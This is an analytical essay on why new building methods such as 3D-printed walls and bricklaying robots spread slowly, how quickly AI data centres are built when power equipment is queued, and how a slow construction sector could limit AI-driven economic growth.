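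Even a willing builder has to persuade other people. Boland and colleagues list developers, large owners, subcontractors and code officials among those who decide whether to use a new method. Engineers who fear personal liability tend to keep to methods with a long record. The United States has roughly 100,000 builders and remodelers, so a seller may have to repeat the effort many times. Potter (2021) argues in *Why It's Hard to Innovate in Construction* that selling a new method mostly doesn't get easier, even after the seller has won one big client.

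Products that fit into existing work have done better. Vernon observes that almost every advance in construction has been small enough for one person to carry, such as wallboard, power tools and plastic pipe. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, reports that the most successful robots have also been small, adaptable machines that do repetitive jobs, though larger ones are starting to catch on. A contractor can try a small machine on one job and go back to the old way the next day.

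### ICON, FBR and Katerra

ICON, a Texas company that prints walls from a concrete-like material, started in 2017, according to Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares. In March 2018 it built the country's first permitted 3D-printed home, a 350-square-foot house that took 48 hours. By August 2021 it had delivered only a little over two dozen homes, The Real Deal (2021) reported. More than half were for people experiencing homelessness or chronic poverty, which suggests that its first customers cared about more than price.

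ICON's first homes for sale on the open market came in 2021, four years after its founding. Its partner called them the country's first (Bauguess, 2021, *3Strands Announces Country's First 3D-Printed Homes for Sale*), but a New York company had made a similar claim a month earlier (The Architect's Newspaper, 2021). Also in 2021, ICON announced plans to print 100 houses with Lennar (Dwell, *Icon's Massive Neighborhood of 3D-Printed Homes in Texas Is Almost Finished*). The first model house was not complete until the summer of 2023 (Dezeen). ICON has since completed the development, though Lennar handled the roofs and finishes (NASA).

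The US Army is another large early customer. In January 2026, ICON won a $62.8 million contract for barracks in Texas, and the first of ten opened that August, according to Building Design+Construction's *First of 10 3D-printed barracks opens at Fort Bliss* (2026).

ICON first let other builders reserve its 3D printers in March 2026, after it had completed more than 245 homes and other structures. It expects to deliver the first printers in early 2027, about ten years after its founding (ICON, 2026). The new printer lists for $899,000, and ICON has raised $200 million, partly to manufacture it (Thibault, 2026, *3D-printing giant Icon raises $200M*).

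The bricklaying-robot company FBR has moved more slowly. It listed on the Australian stock exchange in 2015, after its founder had built a prototype, and completed its first commercial building in September 2020, according to The Market Online. In November 2021 it won a contract worth 630,000 Australian dollars to supply the walls and foundations of 16 townhouses, which it finished in 2024.

FBR had to prove its robot again to sell in the United States. It first obtained certification for the adhesive it uses in place of mortar, according to FBR's *The journey so far*. The robot then had to pass an acceptance test in Florida, where an independent engineer checked the structures it built. Passing released a $600,000 payment from the venture arm of CRH, a building materials group, according to Inspenet's *Hadrian X construction robot successfully completed testing in the U.S.* FBR followed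 this with nine demonstration homes and then another for PulteGroup, which ShareCafe's *FBR completes first U.S. home using Hadrian X for PulteGroup* describes.

FBR still lists binding orders for more of its newest robots as a goal for the next 12 months. Announcements of preliminary agreements are a poor guide to demand. FBR's history mentions one for up to 5,000 homes in Mexico, but records no homes built under it.

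Katerra tried to avoid growing slowly by doing everything itself, from designing buildings to constructing them. It began in 2015 as a supplier of materials, according to Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*. By 2017 it had a factory in Spokane, Washington, and projects under way nearby, Construction Dive reports. In January 2019 investors valued it at $4 billion, according to the timeline in Rose Law Group Reporter's *What does Katerra's demise mean for the contech and modular industries?*. At one point it had more than 700 projects in progress, but it filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

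Katerra won enough contracts, but Korn Ferry suggests that it expanded before knowing what customers wanted. According to the essay *Katerra*, the company planned to mass-produce a standard three-storey apartment building but never opened the factory for it, and mostly built other people's designs, which its panels and bathrooms did not fit well. Construction times probably made this worse. An average American apartment building takes about 19 months from permit to completion, so a building that Katerra started in late 2017 might have been finished in mid-2019, after investors had already funded a much larger company. The pandemic caused further delays.

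### Why slow building also slows adoption

A cautious second buyer wants to see how the first building turned out before ordering. That means waiting until it is finished, and perhaps for another full year to see how it handles heat, cold and rain. A long production cycle therefore delays the next order as well as the current building.

Suppose that it takes 12 months to sell a new method, 9 to build with it and 12 to observe the result. Each round then takes 33 months. If orders grow fivefold per round, from 1 house to 5 and then 25, the number of rounds needed to reach 1,000 is

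ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3.

At 33 months each, that comes to about 12 years. The table shows how the time changes if one or more of the steps gets shorter.

| Change | Months per round | Years from 1 house to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 11.8 |
| Building takes 1 month | 25 | 8.9 |
| Selling takes 1 month | 22 | 7.9 |
| No observation | 21 | 7.5 |
| Selling takes 1 month, no observation | 10 | 3.6 |
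| Selling and building take 1 month each, no observation | 2 | 0.7 |

Much faster construction on its own saves only about three years, because selling and observing take up 24 months of each 33-month cycle. Once those two stages shrink, construction accounts for most of the cycle, and cutting construction from nine months to one makes adoption five times as fast.

The numbers in the example are invented, but ICON's record is similar. Its total rose about tenfold in the four and a half years from August 2021 to March 2026. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes a little over three years, compared with two and three-quarters in the example. The comparison is rough, partly because the later total includes structures other than homes.

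Reaching 1,000 houses a year takes 27 years if orders only double each round, and about 8 if they grow tenfold. That is still only 0.1 percent of American single-family construction. Growing another thousandfold, to the whole market, would take 12 more years even if orders kept growing at the same rate.

Few young companies can wait that long. *The Construction Industry Says It Wants Innovation* (2026) reports that some construction start-ups survive for five to seven years and others for only eighteen months. In the example, a company that failed at the end of its seventh year would have completed six houses and still be building the next 25.

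Slow rounds also delay the savings from repeated production. According to *Where are my damn learning curves?*, unit costs usually fall by 10 to 40 percent each time output doubles. Even at 10 percent, a fivefold increase in output would cut unit costs by about 22 percent. A company that needs a lower price to attract its next buyers has to wait for that saving too.

### How long earlier technologies took

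The light wooden frame that most American builders use today dates from the 1830s, but according to Vernon it took decades to catch on and a few more to become dominant. It needed cheap nails and sawn lumber first, so builders' caution was only part of the delay.

Economists most often compare AI with the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached about half only around 1920. Many owners first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, which few owners wanted while the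 old factory was still usable.

Other technologies have also taken decades to spread. In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Comin and Martí Mestieri showing that how intensively countries used new technologies once they had adopted them explains much of the difference in their incomes in the twentieth century.

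These histories suggest that delays can be long, but they cannot settle how fast AI will spread. Inventions of the 1880s had to travel by ship and printed manual, and a skilled electrician's abilities could not be copied. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about AI's future often disagree more about how technology has changed in the past than about the technology itself.

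### Could AI spread faster?

AI software has spread far faster than electricity did. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. People could try it for free in a few minutes, and a bad answer usually did them little harm. In the terms of the example, selling, building and observing all took less than an hour. This is good evidence that cautious people will adopt something quickly when trying it involves little time, money or risk, but we can infer little from it about whether they would buy a house from an unfamiliar builder.

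Robots that use ordinary materials could avoid some of the delay. Building codes mostly govern the finished building, so a standard wooden frame nailed together by a humanoid robot would need no new approval. ICON's printed walls and FBR's adhesive did not have that advantage. Driverless excavators do, because they dig the same holes as excavators with human operators. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reports that Bedrock fits its technology to existing machines and has it working for established contractors such as Sundt and Zachry. Those contractors do not have to buy a new kind of excavator or change what they build.

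A new firm can also use its own methods without persuading old firms to adopt them. The Dutch company Monumental, which started in 2021, makes bricklaying robots but sells finished walls. *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (Mereu, 2026) reports that the company's first robots could not lay corners. Monumental paid masons to lay them and absorbed the cost, and contractors were satisfied as long as the wall was built. By August 2026, Monumental had more than 150 robots and had worked on over 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain. This was a faster start than ICON's, although a brick wall is a smaller part of a house than ICON's whole wall system.

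Another new firm, Reframe Systems, builds homes itself using robots. It has raised $40 million to build a second factory in Massachusetts (Quirke, 2026, *Former Amazon Robotics executives take on house-building*). But new firms still need permits, loans and customers, and they take on the risk that established builders refused. Katerra took on that risk and went bankrupt. Even Monumental's co-founder, Salar al Khafaji, thinks fully autonomous homebuilding is probably decades away.

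A rich seller could shorten the observation period by promising to cover buyers' losses. In the earlier example of the new wall, covering a $40,000 failure on one house in ten would cost an average of $4,000 per house, or $4 million for 1,000 houses. That is 2 percent of what ICON raised in October 2026. Such a guarantee would work well for scattered mistakes but badly for a hidden flaw in every house, because the seller might not have enough money to cover all the losses.

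Simulation might find some of those flaws before anyone builds. Engineers already calculate whether a beam will hold instead of loading every beam until it breaks, and AI could run such calculations for thousands of designs and weather conditions. Potter recommends codes that set a performance target and leave the method open. Under such a code, officials could give more weight to a convincing simulation, and software like the plan checkers cities are now testing might help them review it.

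The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two replies. FBR had a detailed computer model of its walls, but it still had to build them in Florida for an engineer to inspect. Monumental needed a special nozzle because mortar can behave like a solid or a liquid, and its team learned much of what it knows on real sites. Simulation works best when engineers already understand how a material fails. For a new material, they may first need years of measurements from real buildings. Researchers can speed up ageing in a laboratory with heat and chemicals, but only if they know which conditions to test. For example, someone assessing polybutylene pipes in 1978 would have had to think of testing them with chlorine.

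## How fast are data centres being built when money is plentiful?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Most of the money pays for data centres and the computers inside them. These companies are racing one another and can pay far more than a homebuilder to finish early, so the boom is a test of whether money and urgency can shorten a physical production cycle.

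In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. But a case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers* (updated November 2026), found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

Builders measure data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes. A gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computer hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At that price, the four companies' $730 billion would buy 16.6 gigawatts, slightly more than the 15.7 gigawatts of servers at all 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. The companies are adding less than 16.6 gigawatts, because they also spend on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, and on sites that will open later.

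### Announced capacity and real capacity

In a widely repeated count from February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate found that at least 16 gigawatts of large data centres were due to open that year but only 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the projects to open late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. In 2025, about a quarter of projects ran late and nearly 6 gigawatts opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

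The 16 gigawatts covers the whole world, though some later accounts treat it as an American figure. For the United States, Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts, again with about 5 under construction. Both construction figures date from early in the year and don't measure how much capacity builders went on to deliver.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that the claim in their title is badly wrong. They used satellite images to show that two large companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They say most of the "delayed" projects were announced by inexperienced developers with no equipment on order, and were never going to open in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent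 for sites that others build and rent out.

SemiAnalysis sells competing forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline's. But company figures support its criticism. Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to autumn 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), and Microsoft added about one gigawatt in a single quarter of 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If the world opened only 6 gigawatts in 2025, Amazon would account for most of it, which is hard to believe. Sightline tracks only projects above 50 megawatts that developers have announced since January 2024, so it probably misses a lot.

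Announcements are a poor guide to construction because they are so easy to make. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, nearly five times the state's record electricity demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of that as data centres that will never be built. Developers often pursue several sites at once and build on whichever gets power and permits first.

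### How long named sites take

A large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Sightline. Sites of a gigawatt or more take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI data in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

The best-known fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI says it finished in 122 days after others told it to expect 24 months. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this with 234 days for an average American house. The comparison overstates how quickly the data centre was built, because xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory that already had walls and a roof, and opened it in stages. Epoch AI estimates that it started with computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and had doubled that by February 2025.

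The table compares schedules with results. Its sources are Knuhtsen and colleagues, Quartz (2026) for Colossus 2, AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout* for the original plan at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) for the other sites, which developers are building for OpenAI.

| Site | Size | Planned or projected time | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
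| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 chips at first | 24 months (outside estimate) | 122 days |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first building | 50 megawatts | 4 months | 10 to 11 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1 gigawatt | 12 months | Past 1.2 gigawatts |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | About 24 months | Full computing power within 29 months |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 gigawatts | About 33 months | Under construction |
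| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 gigawatts | About 39 months | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 gigawatts | About 36 months | First power now expected in 2029 |

Abilene could open in phases, unlike a house, which has to be finished before anyone can move in. Its developer, Crusoe, began two buildings in June 2024 and six more in March 2025. By April 2026, four of the eight were running, and OpenAI was using them while crews worked on the rest.

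The New Jersey site, which the developer DataOne built for the cloud company Nebius, was late for reasons that also delay housebuilding. DataOne used factory-made sections, and the outer shell went up very quickly. Then a few suppliers delivered late, which added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than building the shell. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. xAI built all of Colossus 1 in less time than that, so the fast builders must have shortened the fitting-out as well as the work on the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 to 11 months very fast by the industry's standards.

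### Where the time goes

Delivering a working data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, so construction is often less than half of the production cycle.

| Step | Usual wait in 2026 | How rich builders shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Months to years | Holding land in several places and dropping the slow ones |
| Grid connection | 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas | Generating power on site, or buying land with a connection |
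| Transformers and switches | More than a year for most critical items | Ordering before the design is finished, or buying from China |
| Large gas turbines | About 5 years for a new reservation | Using smaller turbines or fuel cells |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months | Reusing buildings, or assembling factory-made sections |
| Chips and servers | Varies with the product | Committing to purchases years ahead |

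Power is now the usual bottleneck. At least three of OpenAI's seven sites will generate their own electricity from gas to avoid the queue for the grid, which saves time but costs more. The extra cost is easy to justify. Google expects its servers to last six years, so $30 billion of hardware loses about $5 billion of value a year, or more than $400 million for each month it sits without power. A gigawatt of servers needs roughly 1.3 gigawatts in total, mainly because of cooling. In October 2025, GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, accepted an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt as a fair picture of the American market, Utility Dive reported. At that price,

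1.3 million kilowatts × $2,500 ≈ $3.3 billion.

If the servers were already on site, a private power plant would pay for itself, excluding fuel, by opening the data centre eight months sooner. An owner who can postpone buying the servers loses less from a delay, but still loses revenue.

In 2024, power was less of an obstacle. Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline, told Latitude Media that the projects due in 2025 predated the surge in demand and today's shortages of labour and equipment. Apparently, a company with enough chips could still find somewhere to run them within months, as xAI did. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a similar shift over a longer period, in which each stage of growth takes AI companies longer than the last. They once rented the small amounts of computing they needed, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips,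 and now have to build large data centres and expand chip factories to keep growing.

Chips still matter. In 2026, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher prices for memory and other components and expected to be short of capacity through at least the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech's AI spending plans reach $725 billion*. In October, it had the money but cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

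The New Mexico site had problems first with emissions permits and then with its gas supply. The software company Oracle and its developer planned two gas-fired power plants, each with permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, they postponed a decision and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbines and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also needed gas, and the only pipeline was still awaiting approval. The state had refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators began a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029.

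Oracle could buy cleaner equipment and get it quickly, but it could not pay to skip the review. Many local limits on data centres have been easier to avoid. Lawmakers in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans by April 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues find that the bans mostly affect places where nobody was about to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that companies can also choose states such as Texas, which has plentiful gas and fewer rules.

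### Making a turbine and waiting for one

When orders queue, the time a factory needs to make something can be a small part of the time a customer waits for it. In July 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts of gas turbines and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. The company had planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year by that summer. At that rate, a turbine at the back of the queue would leave the factory after

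116 / 20 = 5.8 years.

In this calculation, the wait depends only on the backlog and the factory's annual output. Suppose engineers cut the time it takes to make a turbine from one year to six months, but the factory still finished 20 gigawatts a year. The customer would still wait 5.8 years, because the same number of turbines would have to be finished first. The order would spend six months less in production and six months more in the queue. Raising output to 30 gigawatts a year would cut the wait to 3.9 years.

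The queue has been growing quickly. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and signed agreements for another 20, according to Jaffe (2026). A buyer who waited those three months to order would have joined the queue behind an extra 20 gigawatts of orders, a year of production at the planned rate. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi had one of 35. Some customers may never buy what they have reserved, which would shorten the wait, and not all of the demand comes from data centres.

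A buyer who pays to move up this queue pushes another buyer back. Manufacturers of on-site power equipment now commonly ask for 10 to 15 percent of the price in advance to hold a place. On a $3.3 billion order, that is about $330 million to $490 million, paid years before delivery. Knuhtsen and colleagues observe that this shuts out buyers with less capital.

### How quickly suppliers add capacity

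Suppliers have been slower to expand than their customers. GE Vernova says it had 62 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations in September 2025, up from the 55 gigawatts that GE Vernova (2025) gives for the previous quarter. It had hired hundreds of workers to raise output to 20 gigawatts a year. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, did not yet see a case for expanding further, but the backlog nearly doubled over the next nine months.

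His caution was reasonable, because expanding production of electrical equipment can take two to three years and the manufacturer has to guess what customers will want after the present rush. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028. Larger factories may also need parts from suppliers that have not expanded. Large transformers need an insulating component that has a quoted wait of three to five years.

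The production cycle for data centres can depend on a second one, for the factories that supply their equipment. A developer who wants a data centre sooner may need a turbine sooner, and the manufacturer must first build a larger factory to supply it. High prices lead manufacturers to start expanding, but they cannot finish within the year.

The wider American economy has responded similarly. *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that manufacturing capacity has grown almost entirely in the industries that make computers, communications equipment and semiconductors. These industries account for about 3 percent of manufacturing output, so even doubling their capacity would have raised the total by only about 3 percent. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. Where the AI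 boom puts the most pressure on American suppliers, it has led to higher prices and more imports instead of a broad expansion in capacity.

The boom could still grow so fast because of imports. About 90 percent of the relevant equipment comes from East Asia, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Fed economists estimated AI-related investment added about 0.73 percentage points to annualized American growth in the first quarter of 2026. It would have added more if companies had bought the equipment at home, since net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. One country can avoid its own factories' delays by buying abroad, but the world as a whole cannot, and the prices of computers and chips have started to rise after decades of decline.

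### Does money buy speed or lengthen queues?

Evidence that money buys speed comes from the fastest sites and from total growth. xAI took four months to finish a job that others expected to take two years. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt sites in two years or less. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a rate that would make it more than five times as large after two years. Microsoft's total capacity doubled in two years.

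Most of that evidence is about size, though. Abilene's 0.8 gigawatts of servers imply about $11.5 billion of spending excluding the computers, more than 50 times the average for large private projects in the Census figures. The site still took about as long to build as those projects do, because many crews worked on many buildings at once. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's next sites will take longer than Abilene, partly because some of them are larger. No gigawatt site in these records took much less than a year.

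The evidence for longer queues is strongest in power equipment, where output has risen far less than orders. If four companies triple their spending while turbine production grows slowly, much of the extra money pays for higher prices and deposits. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would add to the pressure on supply before Hitachi Energy's new factory opens.

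In the first two or three years of a boom, more money mainly affects who gets the scarce equipment. After that, it can increase the supply if manufacturers believed early enough that demand would last. The fastest builders have done well partly because they reserved equipment before their rivals, which not every builder can do.

### What carries over to housing

A builder with an unfinished house loses about $27 a day in interest, on the earlier estimate, while a gigawatt of servers without power loses nearly $14 million a day in value. Expensive ways of saving time, such as building a private power plant or holding spare sites in several states, therefore make no sense for a house. A small developer also cannot easily buy local support. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. A plant at that price would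 add $620,000 per home to a 50-home project. When a county refuses a project, a homebuilder cannot simply move it to another state, as a technology company can.

Some of the cheaper methods also work in housebuilding. A homebuilder can order windows and electrical panels before the permit arrives, and large housing developments already open in phases. But if robots or easier permits suddenly doubled the number of houses under construction, suppliers of these parts would also face a surge in orders. The long wait for windows in early 2023 mostly disappeared within about a year, so queues for house parts may clear much faster than queues for turbines. Weaker demand could explain some of the drop in waiting times, though.

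For now, data centres may be making housing slower to build. They compete with housebuilders for some of the same workers, including electricians, and Meta has named skilled labour as one of the things it is competing for. They also compete for loans. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data-centre investment is pushing interest rates up, but lower investment in housing is offsetting this. A technology company that expects to earn billions from a site can afford a higher rate more easily than a family taking out a mortgage.

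## How far can one slow sector hold back the whole economy?

If a sector that makes up 5 percent of the economy stood still while the output of every other sector rose tenfold, total output would rise about 6.9-fold. If the slow sector made up 20 percent, total output would rise only 3.6-fold. Both figures assume that people cannot easily replace one kind of good with another. It isn't clear which figure fits building, because construction is about 4.5 percent of American GDP, while housing, including utilities and furnishings, takes roughly a third of American household spending.

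### Why a slow sector's share of spending grows

Suppose a factory worker makes one television a week, a bricklayer builds one garden wall a week, and both earn the same. Leaving materials aside, a television and a wall cost the same. New machines then let the factory worker make ten televisions a week. Factories can pay more, so building firms have to match those wages to keep their bricklayers. A wall still takes a week to build, so it costs as much as ten televisions. A household that bought one wall and one television before the change spent half its money on the wall. If it now buys one wall and two televisions, it spends $10 of every $12 on the wall.

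This is the cost disease that Cowen cites, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. The word "disease" is slightly misleading, because the household has become richer. Its purchases used to cost two weeks' wages and now cost 1.2 weeks' wages. But further improvements in making televisions would help it little. If televisions became ten times cheaper again, the household would save less than a fifth of a week's wages.

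In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none of them. But the goods that machines make become so cheap that about two-thirds of income still goes to workers, and the economy grows at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one.

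Automating more tasks raises the machines' share of income, but falling prices for what the machines make reduce it. Aghion and colleagues write that economists do not know enough to predict which effect will be larger.

### The formula

The size of the drag depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace another. At an elasticity of one half, when walls become 1 percent more expensive relative to televisions, people buy only about half a percent fewer walls relative to televisions. Total output is then

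Y = (Σ *s*ᵢ *A*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where *Y* is output compared with today, *s*ᵢ is each sector's present share of spending, *A*ᵢ is the factor by which that sector's output has risen, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is one half, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / Σ(*s*ᵢ/*A*ᵢ).

In words, output is 1 divided by the sum of each sector's share over its improvement. If a 5 percent sector stands still while the rest improves tenfold,

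Y = 1 / (0.05/1 + 0.95/10) = 1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9.

If the slow sector makes up 5 percent of the economy and does not improve, output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times today's level, however much the rest improves. With a slow share of 20 percent, the ceiling is 5 times today's level, and a tenfold improvement in the rest of the economy raises output to about 3.6 times.

The drag is small at first but grows as the slow sector's share of spending rises. Suppose the other sectors grow by 10 percent a year. If the slow sector starts at 5 percent of spending, the whole economy grows by 9.5 percent in the first year, and after ten years it is 2.4 times its original size, compared with 2.6 times without the slow sector. After 24 years, when the other sectors have grown tenfold, the slow sector accounts for 34 percent of spending and the economy's growth has fallen to 6.6 percent a year. If the slow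 sector started at 20 percent, it would account for 71 percent of spending by that point, and the economy would be growing by only 2.9 percent a year.

The results are sensitive to the elasticity, and the ceilings are especially so.

| Elasticity | 5% slow: output when the rest rises tenfold | 5% slow: ceiling | 20% slow: output when the rest rises tenfold | 20% slow: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
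| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 20 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 8,000 | 5.4 | 125 |
| 1 | 8.9 | None | 6.3 | None |

Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks can be no higher than the elasticity between workers and machines. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but note that other estimates are above one.

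Computers offer some evidence that the elasticity of substitution is low. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it. But Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The elasticity between homes and other goods could be different.

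### Free software, and what freed workers do next

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 percent (a factor of 1/0.98), assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between software and everything else. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, that would raise output by about 19 percent.

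These numbers are small because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work don't produce anything else. If those people and the equipment they used were just as useful elsewhere, the output of the remaining tasks would rise by half, and the total gain would be nearly 80 percent instead of 19.

The same assumption matters for a slow sector. The result of 6.9 assumes that the sector's *output* stays fixed. If only its *productivity* stays fixed, workers can move into it from the improving sectors. With an elasticity of one half and workers who can do any job, total output would rise to 8.1 times its starting level. The ceiling on that multiple would be 400 instead of 20, because nearly everyone would end up working in the slow sector, which would then produce 20 times as much.

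Even if a house still takes as many hours to build as it does now, former office workers could build more houses. But extra builders won't help where a zoning law caps the number of homes.

Wages would encourage people to move from cognitive jobs into work such as construction. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues simulate, AI pushes pay in cognitive jobs 11.5 percent below where it would otherwise be in 2030, while pay in other jobs, including construction, is 34 percent higher. But changing occupations takes time, and a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. Nearly one in five cognitive workers in that scenario is unemployed.

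### What past automation implies

To estimate how much of past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each year. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By this measurement, which they call "heroic", the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

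They combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital, and found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They then calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, about 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have disappeared. Most of the gain from better machines therefore came from using them for new tasks. By this reasoning, AI that only gets better at office work will add less and less to growth, and the larger gains will come when machines can do the work on a building site.

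To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They ran it at two speeds:

- **Machines keep improving at their historical pace.** Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.
- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, the equations produce infinite income shortly before 2060.

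The second simulation starts in 2020, and American growth since then has been well below 4.2 percent a year, so its dates are too early even if its logic is right. Infinite income is also a sign that the equations leave out some physical limit.

The results have changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti had machines improving at least 5 percentage points faster than people, with a gain of 19 percent by 2060 in the slower case. In slides from May, Jones puts that gain at 15 percent, and growth in the faster case reaches 13 percent by 2040. These revisions are small compared with the gap between the two cases.

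If a small share of tasks always needs people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, but if machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower case, the two outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so people could live through decades of ordinary growth without being able to tell which one was coming.

Jones's best examples are about single jobs and products. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and faster reading makes the rest of it more valuable. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 and were still spreading slowly more than 20 years later.

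The weak links in these models are tasks that people do, but scarce land and planning rules would hold building back even if robots did all of those tasks.

### Which share is right for building?

The 4.5 percent figure counts only the value construction firms add in a year, mainly wages and profits. It leaves out the materials they buy and everything people do in buildings afterwards. The household figure of about a third is mostly the cost of using homes that already exist, and much of it pays for location. The table shows how much the estimated drag on the economy depends on which figure is used, assuming an elasticity of one half and no growth in the slow sector's output.

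| Slow sector's share today | Output when the rest rises tenfold | Ceiling | Growth the rest needs for the whole economy to average 10% a year over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 7.1 times | 22 times | 11% |
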